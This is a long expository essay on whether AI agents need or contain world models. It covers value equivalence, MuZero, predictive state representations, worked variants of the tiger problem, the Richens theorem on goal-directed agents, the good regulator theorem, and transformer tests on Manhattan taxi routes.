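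Suppose an unreliable lift takes the office robot to the second or the fourth floor with equal probability. For today's delivery, the second floor is worth 4, the third 5 and the fourth 6. A model in which the lift always stops at the third floor is wrong, but it gives the correct expected value, 5, so the robot can still choose correctly between the lift and the stairs. If tomorrow's errand makes the second and fourth floors worth 10 and the third worth 0, the same model gives an expected value of 0, but the correct value is 10.

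Requiring a model to match the truth on more policies and value functions rules out such models. In an environment with 10 states, 4 actions and known rewards, a transition model has 360 free parameters. Suppose a model must match the truth on five independent value functions, under policies that together cover all four actions. By Grimm and colleagues' bound, the set of models that qualify has at most 200 dimensions. With ten independent value functions, only the true model qualifies. As *Deciding What to Model* (2022) points out, the same result means that the fewer policies and value functions an agent needs, the more models will serve it equally well.

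The practical argument for the principle applies to models too small to be right about everything. The usual training method selects the transition model that makes the recorded transitions most probable, whether or not those transitions matter for planning. Grimm and colleagues prove that this method can miss a value-equivalent model even when one is available. They also compared it with training for value equivalence, using models of restricted capacity in simple environments such as a four-room maze and a pole balanced on a cart. Planning with the value-trained models generally earned more reward, especially when capacity was most restricted.

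### MuZero and the plans it can rank

The best-known system of this kind is MuZero, described in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019). One network turns the board or screen into a hidden state. A second predicts the next hidden state and the immediate reward from a hidden state and a candidate action. A third estimates the value of any hidden state and a probability for each possible move. MuZero uses this model to search through sequences of moves, with 800 simulations per search in board games, and favors the moves that the search visits most. In training, the model runs five steps ahead and learns only to predict rewards, values and move probabilities. The hidden state does not have to match the real position or even contain enough information to reconstruct it.

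In Go, chess and shogi, MuZero matched AlphaZero, an earlier system that searches using the actual rules. It also set a new record for average score on 57 Atari video games. In Go, searching with the learned model worked as well as searching with the true rules, even at ten seconds per move. MuZero had trained with searches of about a tenth of a second. This is good evidence that a model can rank plans correctly without being required to represent the board. It is only indirect evidence about hidden environments, since both players can see the full state of these board games, and Schrittwieser and colleagues did not address games like poker.

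He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) found in *What model does MuZero learn?* that the trained model falls well short of value equivalence. They trained 80 MuZero agents on three simpler games and compared the rewards each model predicted for sequences of actions with the real rewards. The predictions were very accurate for short sequences but worsened with length, even when the actions came from the agent's own policy. They also worsened as sequences became less likely under that policy. MuZero's search normally favors moves that its policy network already rates highly. When the researchers removed this guidance and replaced the learned value estimates with random rollouts, planning with the learned model failed completely in two of the games, Lunar Lander and Breakout, and did far worse than planning with the true rules in the third. MuZero's model is therefore most reliable for the plans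 that MuZero would probably consider anyway.

A more recent planner, from *VPFlow* (Hu and Xu, 2026), has a similar restriction built in. It considers only actions close to those in its training recordings, so it seldom uses the model to predict the results of unfamiliar ones. Hu and Xu trained the model on recordings of simulated movement and object handling so that each imagined state would give the right number of steps to a goal, rather than match the real next state. On 17 datasets with direct readings of the state, the planner reached its goals 63.2% of the time on average, against 32.9% for the best comparable method without a planning model. On 13 datasets of images, the figures were 37.6% and 27.5%. It also beat planners that learn to predict the next state. When Hu and Xu added state prediction to the training, the model's prediction error fell by orders of magnitude, but the planner's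 success rate also fell.

The large prediction error that Hu and Xu report is weaker evidence that the model lacks information than it looks. It measures the distance between the model's internal codes for the predicted state and the real state. Those codes could differ but still imply the same distance to every goal. The model might then still have most of the information about where an action leads.

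### States made of predictions

An agent may not need to represent the hidden state. *Predictive Representations of State* (Littman, Sutton and Singh, 2001) replaces it with predictions about tests. A test is a sequence of actions and observations, such as "reset and see 1", and its prediction is the probability of those observations if the agent takes those actions. A predictive state representation is a list of predictions for a few chosen tests, from which the predictions for all other tests follow.

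In an example from Littman and colleagues, a system occupies one of five cells in a row. The action "float" moves it one cell left or right at random, or leaves it in place if it hits an end, and always produces the observation 0. The action "reset" sends it to the rightmost cell and produces 1 if it was already there and 0 otherwise. A belief state for this system contains five probabilities, but Littman and colleagues need only two predictions, the chance of seeing 1 after resetting now and the chance of seeing 1 after floating once and then resetting.

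| Floats since the last reset | Reset now and see 1 | Float, then reset and see 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 0.3125 |

Both numbers keep falling towards 0.2, and no pair repeats, so the pair determines every further prediction. Neither number refers to a cell. Updating a list this short takes a nonlinear rule. If every other prediction must be a weighted sum of the chosen ones, this system needs five tests. Littman and colleagues prove that even a linear list like this never needs more tests than the smallest POMDP has hidden states. Singh, James and Rudary (2012), in *Predictive State Representations*, add that some systems have a finite predictive state but no finite POMDP, including one that needs only three tests.

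These results support the claim that an agent can do without its designer's description of the hidden state. They do not support judging a model by a single task, because a predictive state has to give the right answer for every test. A predictive state can also be insufficient for choosing actions. Kim notes that a state may preserve everything needed to predict observations and still lose distinctions that affect the reward, for example when a hidden feature changes the payoff without changing anything the agent observes.

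In *Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling*, Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) instead trim the state to fit the reward. They start from the internal state of DreamerV3, an existing learned world model, and train a mask that suppresses parts of it. The training favors masks that keep enough of the state to predict the reward and penalizes them for keeping more. In simulated control and robot manipulation, policies that used only the masked state adapted efficiently to new tasks. Their formal target is the set of variables that directly affect the reward, plus those that affect these variables one step earlier. Read literally, this definition can omit variables that an agent needs to plan several steps ahead. For example, if a valve fills a tank, the tank's level drives a wheel, and the wheel's speed earns the reward, the definition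 includes the wheel and the tank but not the valve.

### The tiger problem with one number changed

Changing the task shows what a model that was sufficient for the original task lacks. In the original tiger problem, the agent hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time. It opens a door once it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other, and opening then earns an average reward of 6.7.

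Suppose that the agent's hearing deteriorates and is now correct only 70% of the time. At the same lead, its belief $p$ and the average payoff of opening the door become:

$$p = \frac{0.70^2}{0.70^2 + 0.30^2} = 0.845, \qquad 10(0.845) - 100(0.155) \approx -7.1$$

The same rule now loses money because its threshold is wrong. The counter still works, since each "left" multiplies the odds by a fixed number, now 0.70/0.30 or about 2.3, and so the lead still determines the belief exactly. Opening a door has an expected payoff of about +2.0 at a lead of three and +6.4 at a lead of four, and waiting for four is better even after the cost of the extra listening. The counting agent cannot work this out because it has no record of the payoffs or of how reliable its hearing is. It could not use the new figure and would have to find a new threshold by trial and error, whereas an agent with an explicit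 model could recalculate the threshold using 0.70.

Now restore the 85% hearing, but let the tiger switch doors with probability 0.1 between two listenings. After one "left", the belief that the tiger is on the left is 0.85, as before. By the next listening the tiger may have moved, so the belief becomes:

$$0.9(0.85) + 0.1(0.15) = 0.78$$

The agent then hears "right":

$$p = \frac{0.15(0.78)}{0.15(0.78) + 0.85(0.22)} = \frac{0.117}{0.304} = 0.385$$

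The two sounds no longer cancel, because the older one is partly out of date. If the agent hears "right" and then "left", the belief is 0.615. The counter is zero in both cases, so no rule could recover the belief from it.

| Heard so far | Counter | Belief in "left", 85% hearing | Belief in "left", 70% hearing | Belief in "left", 85% hearing, tiger may switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
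| Left, right | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.385 |
| Right, left | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.615 |
| Left, left | 2 | 0.970 | 0.845 | 0.953 |
| Left, right, left, left | 2 | 0.970 | 0.845 | 0.941 |

The old rule still earns about 1.9 points a round against the switching tiger, instead of 4, because it opens a door only after two matching sounds in a row. But it is no longer the best policy. An agent does better in the long run if it opens the right-hand door after "left, left" but listens once more after "left, right, left, left", where the belief that the tiger is on the left is slightly lower. An agent that relies on the counter can't tell these cases apart, because the counter is at plus two in both.

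The agent therefore needs a new threshold if its hearing gets worse, but a new state if the tiger can move. The new state could be the belief itself, which the agent would move part of the way back to one half between sounds. Here that is still a single number, but other tasks may need far more memory. Kaelbling and colleagues knew of no general way to bound the size of the best controller from the size of the problem. Each of the two changes alters just one number in the description of the environment, so the apparent size of a change is a poor guide to how much of a model will still be usable.

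### Different mechanisms behind the same observations

An agent could predict the sounds as well as possible and still be wrong about where the tiger is. Suppose the tiger never moves, but the agent listens through headphones whose left and right channels are correct at the first listening and then swap with probability 0.1 between listenings. The side the growl seems to come from changes as often as it does with a moving tiger, so every sequence of sounds has the same probability as before, and listening alone cannot distinguish the two mechanisms. Yet after "left" and then "right", the chance that the tiger is on the left is 0.385 if the tiger moves and 0.615 if the channels swap, because in the second case the first sound is more reliable.

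A network that learns only to predict the next sound could therefore predict perfectly under either mechanism, using the same internal belief about where the next sound will seem to come from and updating it in the same way. That belief would not be enough to decide which door to open. Data from opened doors would settle the choice, because the rewards would match one mechanism better than the other.

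Statisticians call this problem non-identifiability. Hayashi (2018), in *Local Equivalence Problem in Hidden Markov Model*, describes how two different sets of transition probabilities can yield the same observed behavior. *Hidden Markov Model Identifiability via Tensors* (2013) notes that one can also add states to a model without changing the observations it generates, for example by splitting one state into two that behave identically. *Finite state space non parametric Hidden Markov Models are in general identifiable* (2013) does give conditions under which the distribution of three consecutive observations fixes both the transition probabilities and what each state emits, apart from the states' names. But that theorem compares models with the same number of hidden states, and the moving tiger has two while the headphone version has four, one for each combination of tiger position and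 channel setting.

Correct values can also fail to determine the environment's mechanism. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a maze with one goal and no randomness, where the best achievable value of a cell $d$ steps from the goal is $\gamma^d$. An agent that values every action correctly can tell which actions bring it closer to the goal, but if several cells are equally far from the goal, the values do not determine which of them an action leads to.

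Some of this ambiguity is harmless. If no possible experiment could distinguish two mechanisms, they have the same predictive state, and no choice between observable outcomes can depend on which is real. The ambiguity matters when a later task involves an experiment that would distinguish them, such as opening a door, but the training task never did.

### Whether any agent has more than a collection

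Defenders of the task-based view can accept all of this and reply that a fuller model would also fail, only later. An agent that stores the reliability of its hearing and the tiger's chance of moving can adapt to both changed games, but it will fail when the headphones are introduced unless its model allows for them. Grimm and colleagues give this reply a formal basis. A finite agent can represent only some policies and some value functions, and a model that is value equivalent for those is as good for that agent as the true model. For example, if the office robot assigns one value to all the upper floors and another to all the lower floors, it cannot distinguish two models that have the same transition probabilities between these groups.

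The defenders can extend the argument to people. Feng and colleagues cite research suggesting that humans plan with compact, task-relevant representations and do not track redundant visual detail. Someone may drive well for decades with a good sense of traffic and braking distances but no idea how the engine works. On this account, every finite agent, human or machine, has only a collection of models, each sufficient for its own task.

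The reply is convincing against anyone who demands a complete model, but it doesn't settle how much a particular collection covers. The counting agent and the agent with an explicit model are both finite and both play the original game perfectly, but the second can adapt to a change in hearing accuracy, new payoffs or a moving tiger by changing a number. A standard that treats the two agents alike leaves out this difference, which people usually want to know about when they ask about world models.

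Task sufficiency on its own is also a weak condition, because every system that succeeds at its task meets it. Kim therefore also requires a world model's state to summarize more than the current observation, change over time in a way that helps predict what follows, and reflect the effects of actions. The tiger counter arguably meets all three requirements, since it accumulates past sounds, its value helps predict the next sound, and it returns to zero when a door opens. So even with these additions, the counter probably qualifies as a world model under the task-based view, though it does not under Li and colleagues' definition.

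Grimm and colleagues' own theorem shows that, in a finite environment, a single model that is sufficient for a wide enough range of tasks must also be accurate about the environment's dynamics. Each independent value function that the model must serve rules out more of the wrong models, and a large enough set rules out all of them.

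## The view that competence across many goals requires a model of the environment

Grimm and colleagues' theorem applies to agents that already have a model. Many agents have no separate model because they have learned by trial and error to choose actions directly from observations. Richens and colleagues prove a related result that also covers these agents. If an agent can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals in one environment, its choices determine that environment's transition probabilities to within a calculable error. Richens and colleagues do not count a record of the current state alone as a world model.

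### Environments, goals and failure rates

The environment in the theorem is a Markov decision process without a reward function. It has finitely many states and at least two actions, and its transition probabilities never change. The agent can reach any state from any other, though this may take many attempts. The agent sees the full state. Its policy is deterministic, so the same history and goal always lead to the same action.

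The agent receives a goal instead of a reward. A simple goal specifies some states or actions and whether they must occur now, at the next step or eventually. A more complex goal combines simple goals into a sequence to be achieved in order, or joins several sequences with "or". Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine, by getting the right result from each of a series of actions, or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth $n$ of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence.

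For every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable chance, where $\delta$ is the failure rate allowed relative to the best policy. If the best policy would get the machine repaired or reported with probability 0.8, an agent with $\delta = 0.25$ must do so with probability at least 0.6. This condition concerns only how often the agent succeeds. Older theorems, such as Leonard Savage's, derive an agent's beliefs from its preferences but have to assume that those preferences are rational. Richens and colleagues do not make that assumption.

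### Reading a probability from a first action

Suppose a stiff door opens with probability 0.7 when the office robot pushes it, and an observer wants to learn this probability only from the robot's choices. The observer gives the robot a goal it can meet in two ways. The robot must flash either a green or a red light, then push the closed door ten times. If it flashed green, it meets the goal if the door opens at most $k$ times. If it flashed red, it meets the goal if the door opens more than $k$ times.

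The first action commits the robot to one option, because a run that begins with the green light can't satisfy the red option. After that, the robot can't improve its chances. It can always get back to the closed door eventually, and the goal has no deadline, so the number of openings follows a binomial distribution that depends only on the door. The robot should therefore choose the color whose option is more probable.

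| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ openings | Chance of more than $k$ openings | Best first action | First actions open to a robot with $\delta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.150 | 0.850 | Red | Red |
| 6 | 0.350 | 0.650 | Red | Red or green |
| 7 | 0.617 | 0.383 | Green | Red or green |
| 8 | 0.851 | 0.149 | Green | Green |

A perfect robot switches from red to green at $k = 7$, and dividing 7 by the ten pushes gives an estimate of 0.7. A robot with $\delta = 0.5$ may choose the worse option whenever it is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. Its first green light can come at $k = 6$, 7 or 8, so the estimate lies between 0.6 and 0.8.

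The same procedure works for any transition from a state $s$ to a state $s'$ under an action $a$. Richens and colleagues prove that the error of the estimate $\hat{P}$ satisfies

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Each push adds two simple goals, one for pushing the door and one for the result, and the light adds another. Ten pushes therefore make a goal of depth 21. For a transition with a probability of 0.5, the bound takes these values:

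| Goal depth | Attempts | $\delta = 0$ | $\delta = 0.5$ | $\delta = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 5 | 0.224 | 0.316 | 0.707 |
| 101 | 50 | 0.071 | 0.100 | 0.224 |
| 1,001 | 500 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.071 |

An agent that is only a tenth as likely to succeed as the best policy still reveals the probability of a transition to within 0.071, provided it keeps to that standard up to depth 1,001. Rare transitions are harder to estimate. If a transition has a probability of 0.01, the error bound at depth 101 is 0.014 even for a perfect agent, which is larger than the probability itself. When its choices concern 50 attempts, a perfect agent would choose the same way if the transition were impossible.

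The theorem requires competence at every goal up to depth $n$, but the proof uses only a small set, one for each value of $k$ and each transition. The procedure is the same for every agent and environment, so the model it recovers can't come from the procedure itself. Richens and colleagues contrast this with probes, where it can be unclear whether the model is in the agent, the probe or both.

### Agents that look one step ahead

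The argument depends on multi-step goals. Richens and colleagues call an agent "myopic" if it is competent only at goals that its next state must satisfy, and they prove that even a perfect myopic agent need not reveal anything about a transition probability. It only has to know which action is most likely to reach each set of states. If the lift is more likely than the stairs to get the robot to the fourth floor in one step, the robot should take the lift, whether the chances are 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1.

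The proof uses an extreme case, an environment in which all actions have the same effects. Every choice is then optimal, so the agent's choices are compatible with any probability between 0 and 1. In an ordinary environment, a myopic agent's choices would rank the actions but would not determine any of the probabilities. Choices made in pursuit of a deep goal can determine them, because such a goal makes the agent compare different numbers of repetitions of the same event.

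### How competent an agent has to be

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible results in any state. Their agents learned from 500 to 10,000 random steps. For goals of depth up to 10, the mean error in the recovered probabilities was 0.171 for agents trained on 500 steps and 0.066 for agents trained on 10,000. For goals of depth up to 600, the errors were 0.155 and 0.031.

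Deeper goals improved the recovered model far more for the experienced agents, probably because deeper goals reveal an agent's beliefs more precisely, and after only 500 steps those beliefs were poor. Each agent estimated an explicit transition model from its steps and planned with it, although the procedure saw only the agent's choices. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the procedure can recover a model from behavior, but only the theorem supports the claim that an agent trained without an explicit model will acquire one.

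At every depth and with every amount of experience, the agents failed completely at some goals, so their worst-case $\delta$ was 1. The theorem gives no guarantee at that value, yet the recovered models were fairly accurate on average. This can happen because the simplified procedure compares a long run of successes with a long run of failures. If a transition has a probability of 0.55, then 50 successes in a row are about 23,000 times as likely as 50 failures in a row. An agent that estimates the probability at 0.49 will choose the run of failures and almost certainly do far worse than the best policy, even though its estimate is off by only 0.06.

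Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, argue that we shouldn't expect a real agent to have a uniform failure rate. They prove that if an agent is suboptimal and chooses its actions based only on the current state and the goal, then for any limit $\delta$ below 1, some goal is deep enough to break it. Small shortfalls can build up. For example, an agent that is 99% as likely as the best policy to complete each of 69 independent sub-goals is only about half as likely to complete them all.

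The proof doesn't cover agents with a memory, which an agent usually needs to follow a long sequence of sub-goals. The result doesn't contradict the original theorem, which fixes the depth in advance. But it weakens Richens and colleagues' suggestion that one could recover an arbitrarily accurate model from an agent with a high failure rate by making the goals deep enough, because an imperfect agent may not stay within any fixed failure rate as the goals deepen.

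Lu and colleagues propose judging an agent one transition at a time. They look for transitions where the agent rarely fails at goals that depend on that transition alone, and prove a tighter bound on the error for these. In a maze of 625 cells, they placed a key and a door at transitions that passed this test and a pen and paper at transitions that failed it. The agent took nearly the best route to fetch the key and open the door, but often got stuck in loops when it had to write on the paper. Some of this difference follows from how the test is defined, since it requires the true transition probability or a good estimate of it, and a transition passes only if the agent's choices are consistent with that figure. The result still illustrates how uneven an agent's knowledge of a single environment can be.

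Lu and colleagues also prove that if an agent is not competent at some set of goals, one can construct a false model of the environment in which the same behavior would count as competent. An observer who knows only the agent's choices, and doesn't check them against the real environment, could therefore recover the wrong model.

### Random choices and hidden states

Richens and colleagues assume that the agent never acts at random and always sees the full state. Santiago Cifuentes (2026) removes both assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

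He first deals with random choices. The observer now looks for the value of $k$ at which the agent becomes more likely to flash green than red. This works only if the failure rate is below one half. An agent that chose its color by coin toss would succeed half the time for every $k$. Even the best policy's success rate can't exceed 1, so the coin-tosser's failure rate is never above one half, yet the observer can learn nothing about the door from its choices. The new bound is also looser than the original theorem's. For a probability of 0.5 and a depth of 101, it rises from 0.071 to 0.11 for a perfect agent. For $\delta = 0.4$, the new bound is 0.18.

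Cifuentes also finds much simpler goals that work for agents that don't randomize. Written out as sequences, "at most 25 openings in 50 pushes" covers more than 600 trillion different orders of events. His goals each have just two, a run of successes and a run of failures. Suppose a perfect robot would rather bet on a door opening twice in a row than on it staying shut ten times in a row, but would rather bet on the ten failures than on three openings in a row. The door's probability of opening must then be between about 0.245 and 0.302.

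The extension to hidden states matters more here, and its proof is short. In the four-cell corridor, three cells look identical and an attempt to move east succeeds with probability 0.9. One option in a goal might be to try moving east from cell 1 ten times and reach cell 2 more than eight times. The robot can't tell when it is in cell 1, but if it moves at random for long enough, it will make ten such attempts without knowing it, and each will succeed with probability 0.9. The chance of more than eight successes is therefore 0.736, the same as if the robot could see where it was. The robot's only real decision is again its first action, so the same bound applies.

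Cifuentes calls the result somewhat counterintuitive because it holds even if every state looks the same and the agent can never learn anything about where it is. He explains it with three observations. The first is that the goals require almost no skill, because after the first action the best policy can move at random. The agent only has to work out which option random movement is more likely to achieve.

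His second point is the most serious caveat: the goals refer to the true hidden states, but the agent sees only observations. The agent can therefore achieve a goal without knowing it, and it must know probabilities that its observations may never reveal to choose the right first action. A learner would have to get this knowledge elsewhere, most obviously from a trainer who can see the hidden states and score its attempts.

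If the goals refer to observations instead, the guarantee fails. In the extreme case where all states produce the same observation, the transition probabilities don't affect whether the agent achieves such a goal, so an agent can be optimal for every goal and know nothing about the underlying world. Cifuentes leaves open which transitions one could recover in less extreme cases.

Third, moving at random is optimal only because the agent loses nothing by being slow. If a goal also rewarded speed, the best policy would depend on much more than one transition probability, and Cifuentes notes that the theorem might then be false.

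The second caveat also matters in less extreme cases, such as the tiger problem. No goal about the sounds can distinguish a tiger that switches doors from headphones that swap channels, so an agent could perform perfectly on all such goals without modeling the right mechanism. *Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability* (2026) gives another example, in which two hidden environments produce all observations with the same probabilities but have different transition dynamics.

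In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav avoid this difficulty by making a more modest claim about hidden environments. They assume that an observer can restart the environment, recreate a given history and query the agent again from there. Under this assumption, they show that an agent that is optimal for a rich enough class of goals must encode a predictive model of the environment's observation dynamics. Reaching nearly the same belief state, instead of recreating the history exactly, adds only a small error and greatly reduces the number of trials. Like a predictive state representation, the encoded model doesn't specify the mechanism that produces the observations.

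### Whether a table of answers would count

Richens and colleagues published their theorem in conference proceedings as *General agents need world models*, with "need" replacing "contain" in the title. They say they prove only that the agent's policy encodes a model, and they make no claim about whether the agent uses it, for example to plan, or about what the agent knows. Neither title should therefore be taken to mean that the agent consults a model when it acts. Evidence that an agent plans internally has to come from examining the agent itself.

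Suppose an agent has no machinery for prediction and simply looks up the right action for every goal and history in a table. It would satisfy the theorem's conditions perfectly, so by this standard it contains a world model. Li and colleagues, however, would not say that their tic-tac-toe program, which also relies on a table, has a model of the game.

A table for every possible goal could not exist, because the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth, but the proof needs far fewer. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. With 50 attempts at each, the table needs about 100,000 first actions, plus 400 entries for getting from any state to any other. A computer could easily store this table, and it would answer every question in the procedure perfectly.

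A better reply is that this table does contain the transition probabilities, though in a clumsy format. For each transition, it lists "red" for every $k$ up to some point and "green" from there on, and the value of $k$ at which the entries switch indicates the probability. An ordinary transition model of a finite environment can also be a table, with one number for each transition, so we can't disqualify this one just for being a table.

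The disagreement is therefore about how the agent organizes its information. If the door becomes stiffer, an agent with an explicit transition model needs to change only the probabilities for pushing that door. The agent with a table of answers must change many first actions and, if its table covers other goals, every answer for those goals that depends on the door. The tic-tac-toe program has a similar fault, because it stores the same position separately for every order of moves that leads to it. Richens and colleagues treat the agent as a black box, so their theorem can't distinguish the two kinds of organization.

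The two standards can also conflict in the other direction. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might learn an accurate model but plan badly with it. Such an agent would fail at many goals, so their procedure might not recover a model that a probe could find.

### Intelligence without a model

Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Representation*, argued for doing without internal models altogether. He divided a robot's control system into many parallel activities, each connected directly to the world through perception and action, instead of into parts that pass representations to one another. Such a robot can sense where a chair is, so it doesn't need to predict where the chair will be. He reported that mobile robots built this way worked without supervision in ordinary offices.

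Richens and colleagues accept that later work has largely supported Brooks, since agents trained without an explicit model can now do many different tasks. But they dispute that such agents avoid the difficulty of learning how the world works. They argue that if an agent can achieve a wide range of deep goals, its policy encodes the environment's transition probabilities, regardless of how the agent was trained. No training method can therefore produce such an agent in an environment too complicated to model accurately.

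Brooks's robots don't meet the theorem's conditions, so they aren't counterexamples to it. They don't accept arbitrary goals, and they can look again before each action. With the either-or goals, an agent loses this second advantage because it must commit itself before it has seen anything relevant. The world can't serve as its own model then, because the agent hasn't yet made the pushes that would reveal the door's stiffness. Some real tasks are like this, including the maintenance robot's choice between attempting a repair and going for an engineer. In others, such as following a wall, an agent can correct its mistakes as it goes and may manage with much less of a model. The theorem for myopic agents gives a formal example.

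### The good regulator theorem

People have long cited another theorem as proof that successful control requires a model. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, consider a system whose events $S$ combine with a regulator's actions $R$ to produce outcomes $Z$. In their airport example, $S$ includes aircraft positions, and $R$ is what the control tower does. They count regulation as successful if the entropy of $Z$, a measure of how much the outcomes vary, is as low as possible.

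The proof is by contradiction. If an optimal regulator sometimes responded to the same event with two actions that led to different outcomes, it could make the outcomes less varied by using one action more often and the other less, so it would not be optimal. All the actions that an optimal regulator uses for a given event must therefore lead to the same outcome. It can always use just one of them and remain optimal. Its behavior is then a fixed mapping from the system's events to its own actions, which Conant and Ashby call a model of the system.

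The conclusion is much weaker than the title. A mapping from events to actions is just a deterministic policy, and it need not contain any prediction of what would happen if the regulator acted differently. As Richens and colleagues point out, it could even assign the same action to every event. A control tower that turned away every aircraft would produce the same outcome every day, so by the entropy criterion it would be a perfect regulator, and therefore a "model" of the airport, without using any information about the aircraft.

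Conant and Ashby also concede that some optimal regulators are not models. For example, a regulator may vary its actions when several lead to the same outcome. They dismiss such regulators as "unnecessarily complex". In a 2021 post, *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth writes that their paper may have the most misleading title and summary he has ever seen in mathematics. Li and colleagues found the idea inspiring but thought its premises were highly unlikely to hold in real settings.

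Richens and colleagues prove a stronger result than Conant and Ashby because they start from a stronger assumption. Conant and Ashby's regulator has one fixed goal, whereas the agent in the newer theorem has to succeed at many goals, and its choices have to change correctly as the goals change. Those changes reveal the transition probabilities. A constant policy would fail because it would flash the same color for every $k$.

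Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, defend the older idea in a different way. They note that artificial life researchers have built many systems that do their tasks apparently without a model, and they show that an observer can still interpret any agent that succeeds at a regulation task as having one. This is close to Brooks's position. Course notes titled *Brooks* quote him as saying that representations appear "only in the eye or mind of the observer". However, such an interpretation need not reflect anything the agent has learned. Richens and colleagues observe that an observer may be able to assign beliefs and preferences even to an agent that acts purely at random, but nobody could work out from its actions how often the door opens.

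## The view that a world model must carry over to new questions

Richens and colleagues' procedure works on agents that can already achieve every goal it sets. Another way to find out what a system has learned about a world is to give it a few example answers to a new question and see how it answers the remaining cases. Suppose the office robot takes the lift to a room and finds it closed. If the robot works from a floor plan, it will treat the same room as closed when it next arrives by the stairs, and it won't assume that the identical-looking room next door is closed too. If it has only memorized routes, it may get both wrong.

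The formal argument for this view starts from the "no free lunch" theorem. Averaged over every function that could have produced the data, no learning algorithm does better than another on cases it hasn't seen. A learner can therefore do well only on the kinds of function it tends to prefer, and this preference is called its inductive bias. A world model limits the possible functions to those that depend on the state, so a system that has learned the world should prefer such functions when it has little data.

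### Routes that end at the same corner

This view grew out of an earlier test of networks that do no further learning. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) considered worlds with a finite number of states, where each move leads to exactly one next state. A network learns such a world from sequences of moves by predicting the next move. Researchers had usually checked whether the network's top prediction was legal, but Vafa and colleagues show that a program can do well on this check without tracking the state. In their variant of Connect Four, players drop discs into seven columns until the whole grid is full. If each column can hold 1,000 discs, a program that picks a column at random names a legal move in more than 99% of states.

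Their own tests build on the Myhill-Nerode theorem, a classic result about formal languages. Two sequences of moves that lead to the same state have exactly the same legal continuations. If they lead to different states, at least one continuation, possibly a long one, distinguishes them because it is legal after only one of the two. The compression test takes two sequences that lead to the same state and samples 30 continuations that the network accepts after one of them, meaning that it gives every move a probability above 1%. The network fails if it rejects any of these after the other sequence. The distinction test takes sequences that lead to different states. Recall is the share of the true distinguishing continuations that the network identifies, and precision is the share of the network's distinguishing continuations that are correct.

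"We needed test beds where we know what the world model is," Vafa says in MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding*. One was a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The researchers took the start and end points of real taxi rides and generated routes between them, written as lists of compass directions. They trained transformers on three kinds of route: shortest routes, shortest routes after random changes to street lengths that imitate traffic, and random walks. Nearly 100% of each network's top predictions were legal turns, and the network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips. The researchers then added detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with a random legal one.

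| Training routes | Probe finds current intersection | Compression | Distinction recall | Valid routes, no detours | 1% detours | 10% detours | 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Shortest, with traffic | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.74 |

The shortest routes in the training data average about 38 turns. At a detour rate of 1%, about a third of rides that long would include at least one detour, and about a third of the first network's rides failed. Apparently, a single detour often caused a ride to fail.

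The network trained on random walks is harder to judge. It handled detours well and nearly always told different states apart, but it failed the compression test for half the states. It scored 100% when the test looked only one move ahead, so its errors appeared only in longer continuations. Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map implied by its routes, and found streets running in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. When they added errors at the same rate to correct routes, the map implied by those routes was much closer to the real one. They concluded that their networks were very far from having recovered the map of New York.

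On the compression test, the Othello network trained on random games scored 0.98 and the one trained on championship games scored 0.00.

### A good map and a poor sense of location

In September 2026, *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas) overturned part of this conclusion by finding a faithful map inside the network trained on random walks. For 99.6% of intersections, the researchers could detect the taxi's presence from the activations at least 90% of the time. Linear probes that took an intersection and a move predicted the next intersection correctly in 89% of cases. When the researchers changed the encoded position to a different intersection next to the destination, the network made the correct final turn from the new position in 93% of 200 trials, and it never made that turn without the edit.

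They then examined 146 pairs of routes from the compression test. In every pair, the activations showed the correct shared intersection after both routes, even in the 94 pairs that failed. The failures arose later in the ride. The continuations often left the taxi still far from its destination after a long journey, a situation that was very rare in training. In that situation, the signal for the current intersection weakened, and overlapping codes for other intersections interfered with it. Moving the destination further away, with the same opening routes, reduced the compression score from 0.98 to 0.17. Strengthening the correct signal throughout the ride raised the standard score from 0.52 to 0.69.

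It was therefore wrong to infer from this network's failed test that its map was incoherent. The same inference looks sound for the other two networks. Only 13% and 17% of their intersections met the 90% standard, and the probes predicted the next intersection in only 24% and 12% of cases. A behavioral test alone could not have distinguished the network with a good map from the two without one, because all three failed it often.

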